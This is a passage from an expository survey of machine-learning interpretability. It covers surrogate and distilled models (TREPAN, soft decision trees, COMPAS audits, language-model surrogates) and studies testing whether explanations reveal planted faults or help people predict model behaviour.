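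Researchers should test the label on text they didn't use to choose it, including text that nearly fits. For "asks for payment", this could include messages that mention payment without asking for it. The test should measure how often text that activates the direction fits the label, and how much fitting text the direction misses. Suppose 90 of 100 new messages that activate the direction ask for payment, but only 60 of 100 new messages that ask for payment activate it. Activation is then good evidence that a message asks for payment, but relying on it would miss 40% of such requests.

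## Distilling a model into a simpler one

Distillation, which trains a readable surrogate on a model's outputs, usually needs none of the model's internals.

"Distillation" also refers to a way of reducing the computation a model needs to run. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained one network to imitate a group of networks, and the field guide *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020) separates their method from distillation for explanation. The resulting network is faster, but people still cannot read it. It should be tested for accuracy, even where it disagrees with the original, whereas a surrogate should be tested for agreement with the original, including where the original is wrong.

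### The procedure

1. Choose the inputs. They can be the training data, new records without known outcomes, or artificial records.
2. Run the model on each input and record the output. Scores and probabilities carry more information than decisions. The loan formula approves people who score 10 and people who score 20, but only the scores reveal that debt alone counts for more than income alone.
3. Fit a readable model to these outputs. Common choices are a decision tree, a rule list (if-then rules in a fixed order, where the first that applies decides) and an additive model (a sum of separate terms, usually one per column).
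4. Measure fidelity on fresh inputs. For decisions, this is the share on which the two models agree. For scores, it can be the typical error or *R*², the share of the variation in the model's output that the surrogate reproduces.
5. Read the explanation of one decision from the surrogate. In a tree, it is the list of conditions on the path that the input follows, the form of explanation that *ReasonX* (2026) uses. In an additive model, it is the list of terms.

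The surrogate may approximate the model on every input or, like LIME's weighted sum, only on inputs near a particular one. For a model that already consists of many trees, such as a random forest, another option is to select or construct one tree to represent it. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) compares this approach with fitting a new model to the forest's predictions.

### Two surrogates for the loan formula

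Suppose an analyst fits a weighted sum to the loan formula's scores, counting the four kinds of applicant equally. The best fit is −7.5 + 25*L* + 35*D*.

| *L* | *D* | Formula | Surrogate | Formula's decision | Surrogate's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −7.5 | approve | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 17.5 | approve | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 20 | 27.5 | approve | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 60 | 52.5 | refuse | approve |

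The squared errors add up to 225, and the squared differences between the formula's scores and their average add up to 2,075. *R*² is therefore 1 − 225/2,075, or about 0.89, which many readers would consider a good fit. But the surrogate gives the refused applicant a score of 52.5, below the threshold of 55, so it approves the one person whose refusal it was meant to explain. Its decisions match the formula's for 75% of people, no better than a rule that approves everyone.

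The rarer refusals are, the less a tree's average agreement with the model shows about how well it reproduces them. If the model refused only applicants with both a low income and high debt, and they made up 1% of the total, a tree that approved everyone would match 99% of its decisions. Using a fitting program that favours small trees can make refusals even more likely to be missed. Suppose the program minimises the share of wrong decisions plus 0.01 for each *leaf*, an end point of the tree. A tree that tests income and then debt makes no errors and has three leaves, for a total of 0.03. A tree that approves everyone has a 1% error rate and one leaf, for a total of 0.02, so the program selects it.

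An analyst can guard against this by reporting fidelity separately for refusals and by comparing the two models' outputs on the case being explained. If the outputs disagree, the surrogate cannot explain the decision.

Even if a surrogate agrees with the model on the case, it may use different inputs. A tree that tests postal area instead of income also matches every decision in the data. The weighted sum has the same weakness. Because *P* equals *L* for everyone in the data, −7.5 + 12.5*L* + 12.5*P* + 35*D* gives exactly the same outputs as the original surrogate. How the 25 points are divided between income and address depends on the fitting software's settings, not on the lender's formula.

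The analyst can tell the two trees apart by drawing *L*, *D* and *P* independently, each with a 50% chance of being 1. The income tree still matches the formula on every record, but the address tree disagrees with it whenever debt is high and *L* differs from *P*, which happens a quarter of the time.

### TREPAN

An early method, TREPAN, generates records in this way. Craven and Shavlik introduced it in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996). It begins with the network's own classifications of its training examples and grows a tree as follows:

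1. Choose the leaf where a new split could improve fidelity most. Its priority is the share of inputs that reach it multiplied by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. A leaf that 40% of inputs reach, with 10% disagreement, has a priority of 0.04. A leaf that 10% reach, with 50% disagreement, has 0.05 and goes first.
2. If fewer than 1,000 training examples reach that leaf, generate more. TREPAN draws each column's value from that column's own distribution, subject to the conditions on the path to the leaf, and asks the network to classify the result.
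3. Find the single condition that best separates the classes, then try to extend it to an *m-of-n test*, which holds if at least *m* of *n* conditions hold. An example is "at least two of: low income, high debt, a missed payment".
4. Stop splitting a leaf when nearly all the inputs that reach it belong to one class. Stop altogether at 15 splits, a limit that keeps the tree readable.

An ordinary tree-learning program has few examples left by the time it chooses the lower splits, but TREPAN can always generate more and label them with the network. Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN's trees with those that C4.5, a standard program, learned directly from the data.

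| Task | Network's accuracy | C4.5's accuracy | TREPAN's accuracy | TREPAN's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (a type of DNA sequence) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four tasks, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. They were also smaller, averaging 10 splits on protein-coding DNA, compared with 155 for C4.5's.

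The fidelity figures are meaningful only in comparison with how often the tree and the network would agree if their errors were unrelated. On promoters, that baseline is about 80%, given their accuracies, because both are usually right. The tree's 85.7% agreement with the network is therefore weak evidence that it captured anything peculiar to the network. The tree also agreed with the correct answer more often than with the network it was supposed to explain.

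Drawing columns independently can also produce records that no real person would have, and some of the tree's 15 splits may describe the network's behaviour on those records. Learning a tree from queries alone can be very slow. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives a provably faster algorithm, but it requires access to the network's internal structure.

### Soft decision trees

A test on a single pixel is rarely informative, so ordinary trees suit images badly. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, let each split use a weighted sum of all the pixels. At a split with weights *w* and constant *b*, an input *x* goes right with probability

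*p* = 1/(1 + exp(−*β*(*w* · *x* + *b*)))

where a larger *β* makes the split more decisive. For the loan, a single split with weights of 4 for income and 4 for debt and a constant of −6 could separate refusals from approvals. The refused applicant's sum is 2, so with *β* = 1 she goes right with probability 0.88, and with *β* = 3 with probability 0.998. Each leaf holds a fixed set of class probabilities, the same for every input that arrives there.

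Frosst and Hinton take the answer from the most probable leaf, so the explanation consists of the weighted sums on the path to that leaf. A tree with eight levels has 255 splits, but a reader needs to read only the eight on the path. Averaging over all the leaves was slightly more accurate, but the explanation would involve every split.

"Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree" describes a decision tree trained on a mixture of the true labels and a neural network's predictions. On handwritten digits, the tree's accuracy was 96.76%, compared with 94.45% for a tree trained on the labels alone and 99.21% for the network. Distillation also raised the tree's accuracy from 78.63% to 80.60% on positions in the game Connect Four, and from 78.0% to 81.0% on a table of measurements of printed letters, where the networks the tree imitated reached 95.9%.

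Frosst and Hinton propose using the tree in place of the network, so the path through the tree describes the computation that produces the decision. The explanation would be less reliable if someone kept the networks and used the tree only to explain them. On the letters, the accuracies alone imply that the tree and the networks give different answers at least 14.9% of the time.

Even when the path through the tree is the real computation, a reader still has to interpret each set of weights as a picture. Near the bottom of one tree, a split separated 3s from 8s using the two areas where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. Splits higher up, which separate large groups of digits, have no obvious description.

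### Comparing a risk score with real outcomes

Auditors often can't query the model. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) assumes an auditor has only a table of past cases with the model's scores and the actual outcomes. The auditor trains one readable model to predict the scores and another, of the same type, to predict the outcomes. Differences between these two models suggest where the scores depart from the recorded outcomes.

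Both are additive models, with a curve for each column and, if needed, a term for each pair of columns:

*h*₀ + Σ *hᵢ*(*xᵢ*) + Σ *hᵢⱼ*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*)

The auditor can subtract one model's curve for age from the other's, but there is no obvious way to subtract one tree from another that has different splits. In the loan example, a pair term for income and debt would make the surrogate exact, since 10*L* + 20*D* + 30*LD* has this form. A surrogate that used *P* in place of *L* would still be consistent with the data.

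Tan and colleagues first tried the method on scores whose workings were partly known. One was a simple score of whether a person stopped by the New York police has a weapon. The method recovered the score's three coefficients (3, 1 and 1) and gave the other columns zero. For a Chicago police score, the method gave weight to the eight columns that the police said they used and none to the eight they said they did not use.

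They then applied it to COMPAS, the reoffending score. Past offences had similar effects on the scores and the outcomes, but age did not. COMPAS gave 18- and 19-year-olds a low risk, although judging by the outcomes their risk was among the highest. COMPAS also rated African Americans as riskier, and white people as less risky, than the outcomes warranted, and it overrated women's risk relative to men's. Past discrimination may have affected the recorded outcomes too.

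These findings are less reliable for COMPAS than for the Chicago score. The surrogate's typical error was about 2 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and a random forest did no better. Adding 3,000 people to the data lowered the error only from 2.00 to 1.98, so a shortage of data was probably not the main cause of the error.

Tan and colleagues suspect that COMPAS uses columns missing from their data. If it does, and those columns help predict reoffending, the surrogate and the outcome model should tend to make large errors on the same people. The correlation between the two models' errors was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and about zero for the other scores. A surrogate that lacks a column COMPAS uses may rely on race or age instead.

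An earlier analysis by the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depends on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems not to be linear, so the race term may only have compensated for the linear model's poor fit. Tan and colleagues include race on purpose, because a score can disadvantage a group without using race as an input. Their result is evidence of a pattern in the scores, but it can't establish how COMPAS calculates them.

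### Students that do not match their teachers

A poor match has an obvious explanation when the surrogate is small or lacks data. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, found poor matches even without either handicap. They studied neural networks, calling the original the *teacher* and the imitator the *student*. The student minimises

−*τ*² Σ *pⱼ* log *qⱼ*

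where *pⱼ* and *qⱼ* are the teacher's and student's probabilities for class *j*, after dividing the raw class scores by a *temperature* *τ*. For two classes with raw scores of 4 and 0, the teacher's probabilities are 0.98 and 0.02 at *τ* = 1, but 0.73 and 0.27 at *τ* = 4. A higher temperature therefore makes the student pay more attention to the less likely classes.

On handwritten digits, a student of the same design as its teacher agreed with it on over 99% of test images. On CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, agreement stayed below 80%, although the student could have matched the teacher perfectly by copying its parameters. When the student imitated a group of five networks, the best of many ways of varying the training images raised agreement to only 86%.

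Using larger students or other network designs did little to improve agreement with the teacher, and Stanton and colleagues found similar problems with text. More data improved agreement on new images but made it harder for the student to match the teacher on the training images. With the heaviest alterations to the images, a student agreed with a teacher with the same network design on only 60% of the images it was training on.

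Students failed to match their teachers mainly because training settled on a poor solution. Training a smaller network for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 raised its agreement with the teacher on the training images from 79% to only 83%. Stanton and colleagues then started students from a mixture of the teacher's final parameters and random ones. The student ended far from the teacher when the teacher's parameters made up 25% or less of the mixture, but reached nearly 100% agreement when they made up 37.5%.

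An analyst who distils a network into a tree cannot initialise the tree from the network's parameters, because the tree has no corresponding ones. Most tree-learning programs don't use the kind of training used in these experiments, so they may avoid this failure, though soft decision trees may not. The general lesson is to measure a surrogate's fidelity rather than infer it from the surrogate's size.

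Stanton and colleagues also provide a good baseline. They trained one student to imitate a teacher and another to imitate a different teacher, then measured how often each agreed with the first teacher. In many cases the second student agreed nearly as often as the first. An analyst can test a surrogate the same way by fitting a second surrogate to another model trained for the same task. If both surrogates match the original model equally well, the first surrogate's fidelity comes from what the two models have in common, not from anything specific to the model that made the decision.

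### Surrogates for language models

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied the same procedure to language models in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*. They asked three older models, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to estimate the kidney function of 20,000 invented patients. Each prompt gave the patient's age, sex, race and creatinine level, a blood measurement. They then fitted a formula to the models' estimates. It was of the kind doctors use, in which each factor multiplies the estimate.

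The multiplier for Black patients was 1.153 for GPT-4, 1.227 for Claude and 1.008 for Gemini. GPT-4 gave estimates about 15% higher for Black patients than for white patients whose other values were the same. Doctors once used a race adjustment of 1.159, which medical bodies have since abandoned. The researchers assigned race at random, so it could not act as a proxy for another column, as it might in the COMPAS data, and this makes the results much better evidence that the models respond to race.

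The formula is less reliable for an individual patient than on average. GPT-4's average estimate was 111.7 and the surrogate's was 111.0, but the language models' answers clustered at particular values while the surrogates' were spread smoothly. In a related experiment on heart disease, Han and colleagues used the surrogate to compute SHAP scores for individual patients. These scores explain the surrogate's prediction, which may differ from the language model's. The surrogates also predicted heart disease in 357,113 real people slightly better than two standard medical scores, but this doesn't measure how closely they match the language models.

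Text has no columns to use as the surrogate's inputs, so they must be defined another way. *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied small language models fine-tuned for tasks such as detecting spam or toxic messages. The method uses the Jacobian lens to find words that the model's activations make it ready to produce as it reads a message. It selects up to a few dozen of these words as yes/no variables, then fits a short logical rule or a weighted sum to predict the classifier's decisions. For one negative review, the variables "worse" and "amazing" were both active, although neither word appeared in the text.

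Across six two-way tasks, J-Miner matched an average of 76.7% of the classifiers' decisions with one variable and 88.8% with 16. Rules based on the words in the text did considerably worse on the five tasks with enough common words for a comparison. But J-Miner matched only 66.2% of decisions on 281 messages that the classifiers got wrong, which are the cases that matter most to someone disputing a decision.

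Gao and colleagues also kept the same variables but refitted the weights to the correct labels instead of the classifiers' decisions. Fidelity barely changed, at 88.7%, and the rules still matched 63.7% of the classifiers' errors. The variables had been chosen using the classifiers' decisions, so this isn't a fully independent baseline. Still, overall fidelity hardly distinguishes a rule fitted to the classifier's decisions from one fitted to the correct labels.

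In a further experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a small text model to predict which variables would be active, so that the rule could run without the classifier. When they also trained it to match the classifier's decisions, fidelity rose from 91.1% to 93.3%, but the model did not reproduce the active variables more faithfully. Users would therefore see reasons that fit the classifier's decisions more often but describe its activations no more accurately.

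In other systems, the readable model makes the decision itself. In *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026), a language model supervises another system, and a tree gradually takes over the cases on which the language model has answered consistently. The tree uses a rule once the language model has confirmed it in more than one episode, and cases without such a rule still go to the language model. The path through the tree is the real reason for each decision the tree makes, but it does not explain the cases passed to the language model. In *From Prompts to Trees* (2026), a language model writes rules, and a statistical procedure arranges them into a tree for classifying tables. That tree can inherit the language model's biases, but it does not explain any decision the language model made.

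### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin would use a readable model from the start, at least for high-stakes decisions. She argues that one usually exists because many models fit a finite dataset almost equally well. She calls these models the *Rashomon set*. If this set is large and varied, it probably contains a model simple enough to read. She attributes the wide choice of models to limited data and does not claim that nature is simple.

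Rudin's practical evidence comes mostly from tabular data. In a 2018 competition, the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. According to Rudin, readable models performed just as well as black boxes, and one that she helped to build won a prize. In a project on failures in New York's electrical grid, performance differed by at most 1% between algorithms when the data stayed the same. Understanding the models helped her team find and correct mistakes in the data, which improved the predictions much more.

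She also argues that opaque models make mistakes in use more likely. If each of the 130 or so entries on a COMPAS form has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. COMPAS also doesn't account for the seriousness of the current charge. A judge could see this omission at once in a readable model but might not know about it in a secret one.

One reply is that a surrogate can be exact. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 how to turn any random forest or boosted tree model into a single tree that gives the same output for every input. This disproves the claim that explanations can never fully match the original. But it hardly affects Rudin's conclusion, because an exact tree that people can read could replace the original. If the exact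 tree is too large to read, an analyst has to simplify it, which reintroduces errors.

Her point about 90% agreement also needs qualifying, because an auditor who has the model's decision can check whether the surrogate gives the same one for that applicant. This check rules out surrogates whose output differs, such as the weighted sum that approved her, but not those like the address tree, which give the right output for the wrong reason.

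A stronger reply is that the complex model can be more accurate. On the heart disease data, Craven and Shavlik's network beat C4.5's tree by 13.5 percentage points. Rudin answers that programs like C4.5 choose one split at a time and never look for the best tree as a whole. She prefers methods such as CORELS, which took under a minute to find the best short rule list for predicting reoffending in data from Florida. She concedes that such searches are computationally hard in general and need expertise that many organisations lack. For images, she relies on prototype networks such as ProtoPNet, but Hoffmann and colleagues showed that these networks' explanations can mislead people.

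The review *Demystifying Post-hoc Explainability for ML models* takes the middle position of using a readable model if it is accurate enough and explaining a black box otherwise. But a company selling a secret model has little reason to look for a readable one. Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. Her weaker proposal would require companies to report how well readable models perform on the same task. Either rule could make companies less willing to develop models for these decisions. Rudin acknowledges this risk for the ban if it applied too broadly.

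Distillation can help produce the readable model, as it did for Frosst and Hinton. But the Rashomon argument also implies that a replacement may reach its decisions for different reasons. An applicant whom the old model rejected still needs an explanation of that model, because the new one might have approved her or rejected her for other reasons.

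## The methods compared on planted faults and with users

The loan example has a known answer. Researchers can create a known answer for a neural network by planting a fault in it, and then check whether explanations reveal the fault. The main experiments of this kind, from 2020 to 2022, used image classifiers that are now outdated. They do not measure how well people can find faults in current language models.

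### Four planted faults

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested input attributions on four kinds of fault:

- *A shortcut in the background.* They put every bird in the training images against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network could then tell empty skies from empty forests with 97% accuracy.
- *Wrong labels.* They swapped the labels of 10% of the training images.
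- *Lost parameters.* They replaced trained weights with random numbers, as in the sanity checks for saliency maps.
- *Unfamiliar inputs.* They gave networks images unlike their training data, such as pictures of clothing for a network trained on digits.

The attributions did best on the shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from 15 methods with an ideal map that gives the whole score to the background and none to the animal. Similarity, measured by SSIM, was between 0.44 and 0.70 for 13 methods and below 0.08 for the other two. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a second ideal map, but that comparison was easier because the second map included the method's own scores for the same background without an animal.

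The maps gave little sign of the wrong labels, since a training image produced a similar map whether the network had learned it with the right label or the wrong one. Maps for unfamiliar inputs could also look normal, even when they ranked the pixels by importance in almost entirely different order from the maps for a properly trained network.

In the same study, 54 people acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs, the predicted breeds and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. The median ratings for the healthy model were 4 with the plain gradient, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients. The median ratings for the model with a shortcut were 2, 2 and 3, in the same order, and some people still recommended it.

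People rejected the models with the other faults more firmly, but mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. Adebayo and colleagues point out that this may depend on the task. Someone who knows nothing about X-rays could not judge a diagnosis in the same way.

### When nobody knows what the shortcut is

A map that highlights a bamboo forest helps only if the analyst looks at an image that contains one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) therefore asked what happens when the analyst does not know what to look for, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They imagined an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the image. This time they tested input attributions, TCAV and influence functions.

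They trained networks to judge age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise ten breeds of dog. In the training images for each faulty network, one class always came with the same shortcut: a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag went with the class "pre-puberty".

A network trained on such images may not use the shortcut, so Adebayo and colleagues measured its reliance with a *spurious score*, the share of images from outside a class that the network moves into that class when the shortcut is added. Suppose a network assigns 200 untagged X-rays to age groups other than "pre-puberty". If pasting the tag onto them moves 180 into "pre-puberty", the score is 180/200, or 0.9. They called a network faulty if its score was above 0.85 for one of the shortcuts, and healthy if it was below 0.1 for all three shortcuts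 and every class.

They then compared explanations in three ways:

- The *known-shortcut measure* compares the faulty network's explanation of an image containing the shortcut with an ideal explanation that highlights only the shortcut. A high value is good.
- The *cause-for-concern measure* compares the faulty and healthy networks' explanations of ordinary images without the shortcut. A high value means that nothing in the explanation would alert the engineer.
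- The *false-alarm measure* compares the two networks' explanations of images containing the shortcut. A high value means that a healthy network may look faulty.

All three use SSIM for attribution maps. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for the hand X-rays.

| Shortcut and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backprop |
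|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known shortcut | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur, known shortcut | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The maps highlighted the tag when it was in the image, and the results for the stripes were similar, but the maps did not highlight the blur. Guided Backprop, which had failed the sanity checks, was the best method at highlighting a known tag but also the most likely to raise a false alarm.

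The false alarms are serious, as Adebayo and colleagues showed by comparing the healthy network's maps of tagged images with the ideal map for a faulty network. For the dog photographs, the healthy network's plain gradient maps had a similarity of 0.76 to that ideal, higher than the 0.71 for the network that did rely on the tag. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut, as Clark and colleagues later found with watermarks.

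The evidence on unknown shortcuts is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal them, yet three of the four methods had low values on the cause-for-concern measure, which is a good result by their definition. The low values may have another cause, because two healthy networks can also produce different maps if they start from different random weights. A difference alone therefore does not indicate a fault, and an engineer with a single model has no healthy model to compare it with.

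### TCAV and influence functions on the same faults

A radiologist marked six regions of the hand and wrist that doctors examine to judge bone age. Adebayo and colleagues used TCAV to test these regions and the shortcuts as concepts. TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when they tested for those shortcuts specifically, but it had trouble detecting the blur even when they tested for it. It produced fewer false alarms than the maps.

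With only the six medical concepts, a statistical test could not distinguish the scores of faulty networks from those of healthy ones. The scores may still have differed, but they gave an engineer no reason to suspect a tag. ACE extracts concepts without being told what to look for, but its first step separated the tag from the rest of the picture in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

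Adebayo and colleagues trained a logistic regression to imitate each network, using the network's activations as inputs, and applied influence functions to the regression rather than to the network. The two models' outputs had a correlation of 0.87, so the rankings explain a surrogate that sometimes differs from the network.

When the image being explained contained the shortcut, more of the top-ranked training images also contained it if the network was faulty than if it was not. This held for all three shortcuts, including the blur. But an engineer would first have to choose such an image, then notice what the training images had in common.

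The faulty networks also did better on a version of the same-class test that Hanawa and colleagues had used, because if every tagged training image is labelled "pre-puberty", a network that matches tags will find examples from that class. Someone who judged the explanations by this test would have gained confidence in the faulty model.

### The study with 200 people

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. Participants saw explanations from SmoothGrad, TCAV or influence functions, except for a control group that saw only the model's predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

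| Explanation | Healthy model, no warning | Healthy model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the group that used TCAV conclusively rejected the faulty model, and only when warned. Even then, the group's median ratings for the healthy and faulty models were only one point apart. The warning also lowered its rating of the healthy model from 4 to 3, so part of the effect may have been general suspicion.

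The explanations were of some use to the people without a warning. Those who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the faulty model a median rating of 3, compared with 4 from those who saw only predictions. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a company might well release a model with that rating.

Adebayo and colleagues recommend using these methods to confirm a suspicion. An analyst using an attribution map or a ranking of training examples should apply it to an image that contains the suspected shortcut. With a map or TCAV, the analyst should also explain the class associated with the shortcut, because explaining why a tagged X-ray did not get a different label could miss the problem.

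### Information that people may not see

A reader may fail to find a shortcut because the explanation contains no trace of it, or because the trace is hard to see. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tried to separate the two by replacing the reader with a program. For each shortcut, they took three steps:

1. Train 100 networks that rely on the shortcut and 100 that do not, starting from different random weights.
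2. Produce explanations from 70 networks of each kind, and train a classifier to tell which kind an explanation came from.
3. Test the classifier on explanations of new images from the remaining 30 networks of each kind.

The *explainer divergence score* is the classifier's accuracy in the third step. A score of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than guessing. Suppose faulty networks highlight the left side of the picture 80% of the time and the right side 20% of the time, while healthy networks do the reverse. The best possible classifier guesses "faulty" whenever the left side is highlighted, and scores 0.8.

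Cardozo and colleagues derive the score from information theory. An ideal classifier's average loss, measured in bits, is 1 − *J*, where *J* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. *J* is 0 if the sets have identical distributions, 1 if they do not overlap, and 0.28 in the example. The researchers report accuracy instead because a real classifier's loss has no upper limit and is hard to estimate.

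This design allows direct comparison between families, since the score means the same for a heatmap, a list of training examples or a set of concepts. It also provides the comparison the earlier study needed, because a difference between two individual networks helps the classifier only if it also appears in networks the classifier wasn't trained on.

The networks classified simple shapes from dSprites (flat) and 3dshapes (three-dimensional). The explanations came from integrated gradients, a version of TracIn and a method that predicts concepts from activations. The table gives the scores when the shortcut was a vertical stripe. "Unrelated images" had no stripe and came from classes that never appeared with one.

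| Explanation | dSprites, all images | dSprites, unrelated images | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.831 | 0.689 | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| TracIn | 0.881 | 0.829 | 0.867 | 0.844 |
| Concepts | 0.707 | 0.596 | 0.720 | 0.636 |

All the scores are above 0.5, even for unrelated images. On 3dshapes, the classifier could almost always use the heatmap of a picture without a stripe to tell whether a network relied on the stripe. Cardozo and colleagues say a person would see nothing in such a heatmap to suggest a shortcut. They did not test this with users, but it fits the ratings in the study of 200 people.

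The finding contradicts the earlier study less than it seems to. The classifier was trained on 140 networks whose condition was known, and the faulty ones all had the same shortcut as those in the test. An engineer with one suspect model and no idea of the fault has no such set of networks to learn from. The classifier may also have detected some side effect of training on altered images, which would show that a network was different but not how. A fairer test of unknown shortcuts would train the classifier on networks that rely on tags and stripes, then test it on networks that rely on something else.

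Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the earlier measures. When they replaced heatmaps with noise, the known-shortcut measure fell only from 1.000 to 0.965. Yet in the earlier study, two images of noise had an SSIM close to zero. The same measure can evidently vary greatly between experiments, so its values need a baseline from the same experiment.

### Can people predict what the model will do?

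People can use an explanation to find a fault in a model, or to learn how the model behaves well enough to predict its answers. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) call a model *simulatable* if a person can predict its answers on new inputs, and they tested whether explanations help people do this.

They used two small neural networks, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. The 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They gave 2,166 answers in two kinds of test:

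- In the *forward* test, people studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They returned to the same 16 examples, now with explanations, and predicted again.
- In the *counterfactual* test, people saw an input and the model's output, then predicted the output for an altered version of the input. They did this first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

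The model was right on half of the test inputs and wrong on the other half, so people could not predict its answers just by working out the correct ones. In the forward test, the explained examples were also different from the test inputs, because a LIME explanation shows the model's predicted probability, and people who saw one beside a test input could have copied the answer from it.

Hase and Bansal compared LIME, short rules called anchors, a path of edits that changes the model's output, similar examples from a prototype network, and a combination of all four. Two results were statistically significant. LIME raised accuracy on the census data by 11.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9 points, and prototypes raised it in the counterfactual tests by 9.5 points, with a similar margin.

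Even these two results are uncertain. The analysis contained 20 estimates, and about one in 20 would pass the usual threshold by chance if no explanation had any effect. The margins are also wide, so some of the other methods may have helped even though the study could not detect it.

One film review shows that readers need an explanation to help them predict when a model's answer will change. The model called a review of a "bittersweet film" positive, but called it negative when "bittersweet" was replaced with "teary" and two other words were changed. The anchor explanation was that "bittersweet" was enough for a positive answer, which didn't help readers predict the answer without that word. LIME gave small weights to five words, including the three that changed, so readers had no sign from them that the answer would change. After seeing explanations, people made only 7 correct predictions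 out of 13.

People also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. LIME and the combination had the highest average ratings, but the combination did not clearly improve predictions. On the reviews, an increase in an explanation's rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 points. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that ratings are related to usefulness, though they do not claim that the two are unrelated. A developer who asks users whether they like an explanation may therefore learn little about whether it helps them.

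### Heatmaps against similar images

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, gave people a more practical task. Participants saw a photograph, a network's label for it and the network's confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three training images of the chosen class that were closest to the photograph in the network's activation space. One kind of heatmap came from a program that marks the most prominent object in any picture without using the classifier.

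The study tested 320 people on either everyday ImageNet photographs or photographs of dog breeds. The network had labelled a third of the photographs correctly and a third incorrectly. It had also mislabelled the remaining third, because of faint noise added to mislead it. The table gives people's average accuracy.

| What people saw besides the photograph | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence | 72.4% | 61.7% |
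| The same, with Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| The same, with Extremal Perturbation, a removal method | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| The same, with the map of prominent objects | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| The same, with three similar images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Similar images worked best on ImageNet, where they were significantly better than Grad-CAM and the map of prominent objects. On dogs, people did significantly worse with similar images or Extremal Perturbation than with no explanation. Nguyen and colleagues think that similar images help when they look clearly different from the photograph, as when a network mistakes a bee-eater for a lorikeet. A wrong but closely related breed of dog looks like a match to most people, so the images made them accept the error.

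Two thirds of the labels were wrong, so anyone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, more than any group achieved on the dogs. People tended to trust the network too much, and most of the explanations made this worse.

When Nguyen and colleagues left out the images with added noise and reweighted the rest to match their normal frequency, the results improved. On ImageNet, a rule that accepted labels above a certain confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw the confidence reached 84.8%, and people who also saw heatmaps reached up to 88.8%. On dogs, the rule scored 81.1%, and only people shown similar images did better, at 82.9%.

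In the table, the map of prominent objects helped people about as much as Grad-CAM did. The map contains no information about the classifier, so any help people got from a heatmap may have come from having their attention drawn to the object.

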